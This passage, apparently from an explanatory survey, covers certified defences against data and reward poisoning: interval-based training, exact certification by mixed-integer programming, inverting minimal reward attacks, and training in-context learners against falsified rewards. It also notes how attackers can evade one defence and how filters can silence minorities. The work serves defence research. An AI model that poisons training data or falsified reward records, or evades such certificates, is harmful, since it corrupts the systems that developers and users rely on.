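Larger models need the interval version, which usually adds less time than training takes. In one test, the team updated the last layer of a network that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed a disease that the network hadn't seen before, and the attacker could mislabel some of these. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, a fifth of the scans showing the new disease. The certificate weakened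 faster when the attacker could also alter the images.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition and vote gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training at every level of poisoning. However, partition and vote used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. Abstract Gradient Training beat randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped. Intervals work poorly when there are many classes, so the researchers first compressed each picture to 32 numbers. The compression was safe only because the attacker couldn't change the pictures.

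### Exact certificates

In February 2026, some of the same researchers published *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), which puts the attacker's choices, the whole training run and the final test into a single problem. This formulation also rules out combinations of parameters that no dataset produces, which limits on each parameter still allow.

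The solver computes lower and upper bounds on the damage the worst possible attack can do. Any poisoned dataset it finds is a real attack, so the damage that dataset causes is a lower bound. Mathematical relaxations of the problem give the upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found the best possible attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

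This also solves exactly the bilevel problem that attackers usually tackle by gradient ascent, but only for tiny systems. All the tests used a single linear layer with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten input features. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. Earlier methods, including interval-based training, certified an accuracy of 0% in all these settings, so the new certificates are an improvement. They are probably most useful as a standard for checking faster methods. They also assume a fixed starting point and a fixed data order.

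### When the data depend on the learner

A developer can easily fix the order of the training data for a classifier by saving the random seed. A fixed order is also possible for a reinforcement learner with a fixed dataset. Bootstrapping need not be an obstacle there, because the targets depend on parameters with known limits. If the estimate for the next state lies in [0.09, 0.11], the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target lies in [0.081, 0.099]. Intervals can propagate this uncertainty, though they would widen faster than with fixed labels.

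A learner that gathers its own data breaks the assumption. In the two-step example, let θ be the estimated value of going left, and suppose the estimate for going right is 0.1. After one step θ lies between 0.09 and 0.11, so some poisoned labels make the learner go left and others make it go right. The second batch contains different records in the two cases, so the method has no single batch to work with. A program could follow both cases separately, but if each step doubled the number of cases, there would be over a million after 20 steps. It would also need to know what would have happened after actions the learner never took. COPA's search grows in the same way, and it covers only the choices of policies that are already trained.

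Learners that gather their own data aren't necessarily easier to poison than those trained on a fixed dataset. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear tasks, making a learner robust is strictly harder with a fixed dataset. Theorists have also designed learners that tolerate a limited number of corrupted episodes. According to Liu and colleagues, such theoretical guarantees usually bound how far the learner falls short of an ideal policy that nobody can compute in practice. The guarantees show how the damage grows with the amount of poisoning, but they don't tell a developer how much damage to expect in a particular system.

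Another approach is to work backwards from the false rewards to what the true ones might have been. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead of all others by a chosen margin. Such an attacker stops once the target reaches that margin, so if an alternative trails the best policy by exactly the margin, the attacker may have pushed it down.

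Suppose left truly earns 1 and right earns 0.5, and the attacker wants right to lead by 0.1. The smallest change lowers left to 0.7 and raises right to 0.8. The learner sees a lead of exactly 0.1 and concludes that the true rewards are 0.7 + α for left and 0.8 − α for right, for some unknown α of zero or more. If it goes left with probability p, its true expected reward is

0.8 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

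When p is below ½, a large enough α makes this arbitrarily low. The safest choice is p = ½, which earns 0.75 for any α. The learner would have earned 0.5 if it had trusted the rewards and 1 if it had known the truth, so the defence recovers half the loss.

In longer tasks, each policy has a list ψ of how often it takes each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest poisoned score that satisfies

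(ψ of the alternative − ψ of the target) · (ψ of the learner's policy) ≥ 0

for every suspicious alternative. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's true score is never below its score under the false rewards. In a navigation task with nine states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. The defence did much better than −0.26 as long as it didn't underestimate the attacker's margin.

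An attacker who knows about the defence can evade it by choosing a larger margin than the learner expects, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. The learner then sees no suspicious alternatives and adopts the target policy. If the learner expects too large a margin, it may suspect honest rewards. When the true rewards are 0.7 and 0.8, for example, hedging lowers the learner's reward from 0.8 to 0.75 with no benefit. Random noise in the rewards also hides the exact ties that the method looks for. The defence needs a finite list of states and knowledge of how actions lead from one to another, and the team left large tasks with neural networks for later work.

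### Learning without changing parameters

Some recent learners adapt to a new task without changing their parameters. One example is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained in advance on many tasks. In a new task, it predicts the best next action from the record of its actions and rewards so far. An attacker can mislead it by falsifying rewards in that record. This isn't data poisoning in the strict sense because, as with prompt injection, no parameters change. But the network carries out a learning procedure as it processes the record, and the false rewards affect that procedure much as they affect an ordinary learner.

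In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026, first released in 2025), Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović train such a network against simulated attackers. Each training task has its own attacker, which can falsify rewards on a set fraction of the steps and is penalised for large changes. The attackers learn by REINFORCE to lower the network's true reward, while the network learns to identify the best action despite the falsified rewards. The trained network significantly outperformed standard bandit algorithms against a learned attacker, including some algorithms designed to resist corrupted rewards. The advantage also held against attackers that adapt to the network's behaviour and in tasks with several states.

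The method suits learners that gather their own data, because the network is trained in that situation. But it gives no certificate, so kinds of attack that were absent from training might still succeed. Training also needs clean versions of the tasks and a source of correct actions, which a developer is more likely to have in a simulator than in a live recommender.

### Outliers and minorities

A filter that removes unusual data may remove honest users' data along with attackers'. Suppose 90 users want a model to output 1 and 10 sincerely want −1. The plain average is 0.8. A rule that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values gives 1, which ignores the minority. If the ten were fake accounts, 1 would be the right answer. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these numbers can't be right in both.

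Han and colleagues' experiments show a similar effect with image classes instead of opinions. SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures when they picked the checked clean pictures at random, compared with 180 to 220 when they took equal numbers from each class. With 20 random picks from ten classes, about one class on average has no checked example, so SAGE has little evidence that pictures in that class are clean. Differential privacy can also harm small groups. Sosnin and colleagues cite a survey which found that private training can have discriminatory effects. This is plausible, since clipping shrinks the large gradients from people the model serves badly, and noise hides patterns that appear in only a few records.

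Leaving the data unfiltered doesn't protect minorities either. If ten attackers submit −99 instead of −1, the plain average falls to −9, which suits nobody. When submitted values have no limit, the people who submit the most extreme data have the most influence on the average, and a sincere minority rarely submits extreme data.

A developer can reduce the conflict by limiting each person's influence instead of removing people. If the program clips gradients to between −0.5 and 0.5, the result for the 90 and the 10 settles at about 0.94. The minority still moves the result, but by less than its share would justify, and attackers who submit −99 move it no further. Checking examples from every group, as the balanced version of SAGE did, also helps if the developer knows which groups exist.

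It also matters whether the model has to give everyone the same answer. A recommender makes a separate list for each user, so it can give people with unusual tastes unusual recommendations without changing anyone else's. An operator can also judge accounts by where they come from rather than by the opinions they express, for example by checking that a real person opened each one. That check would catch invented users, but not real people who rate dishonestly.
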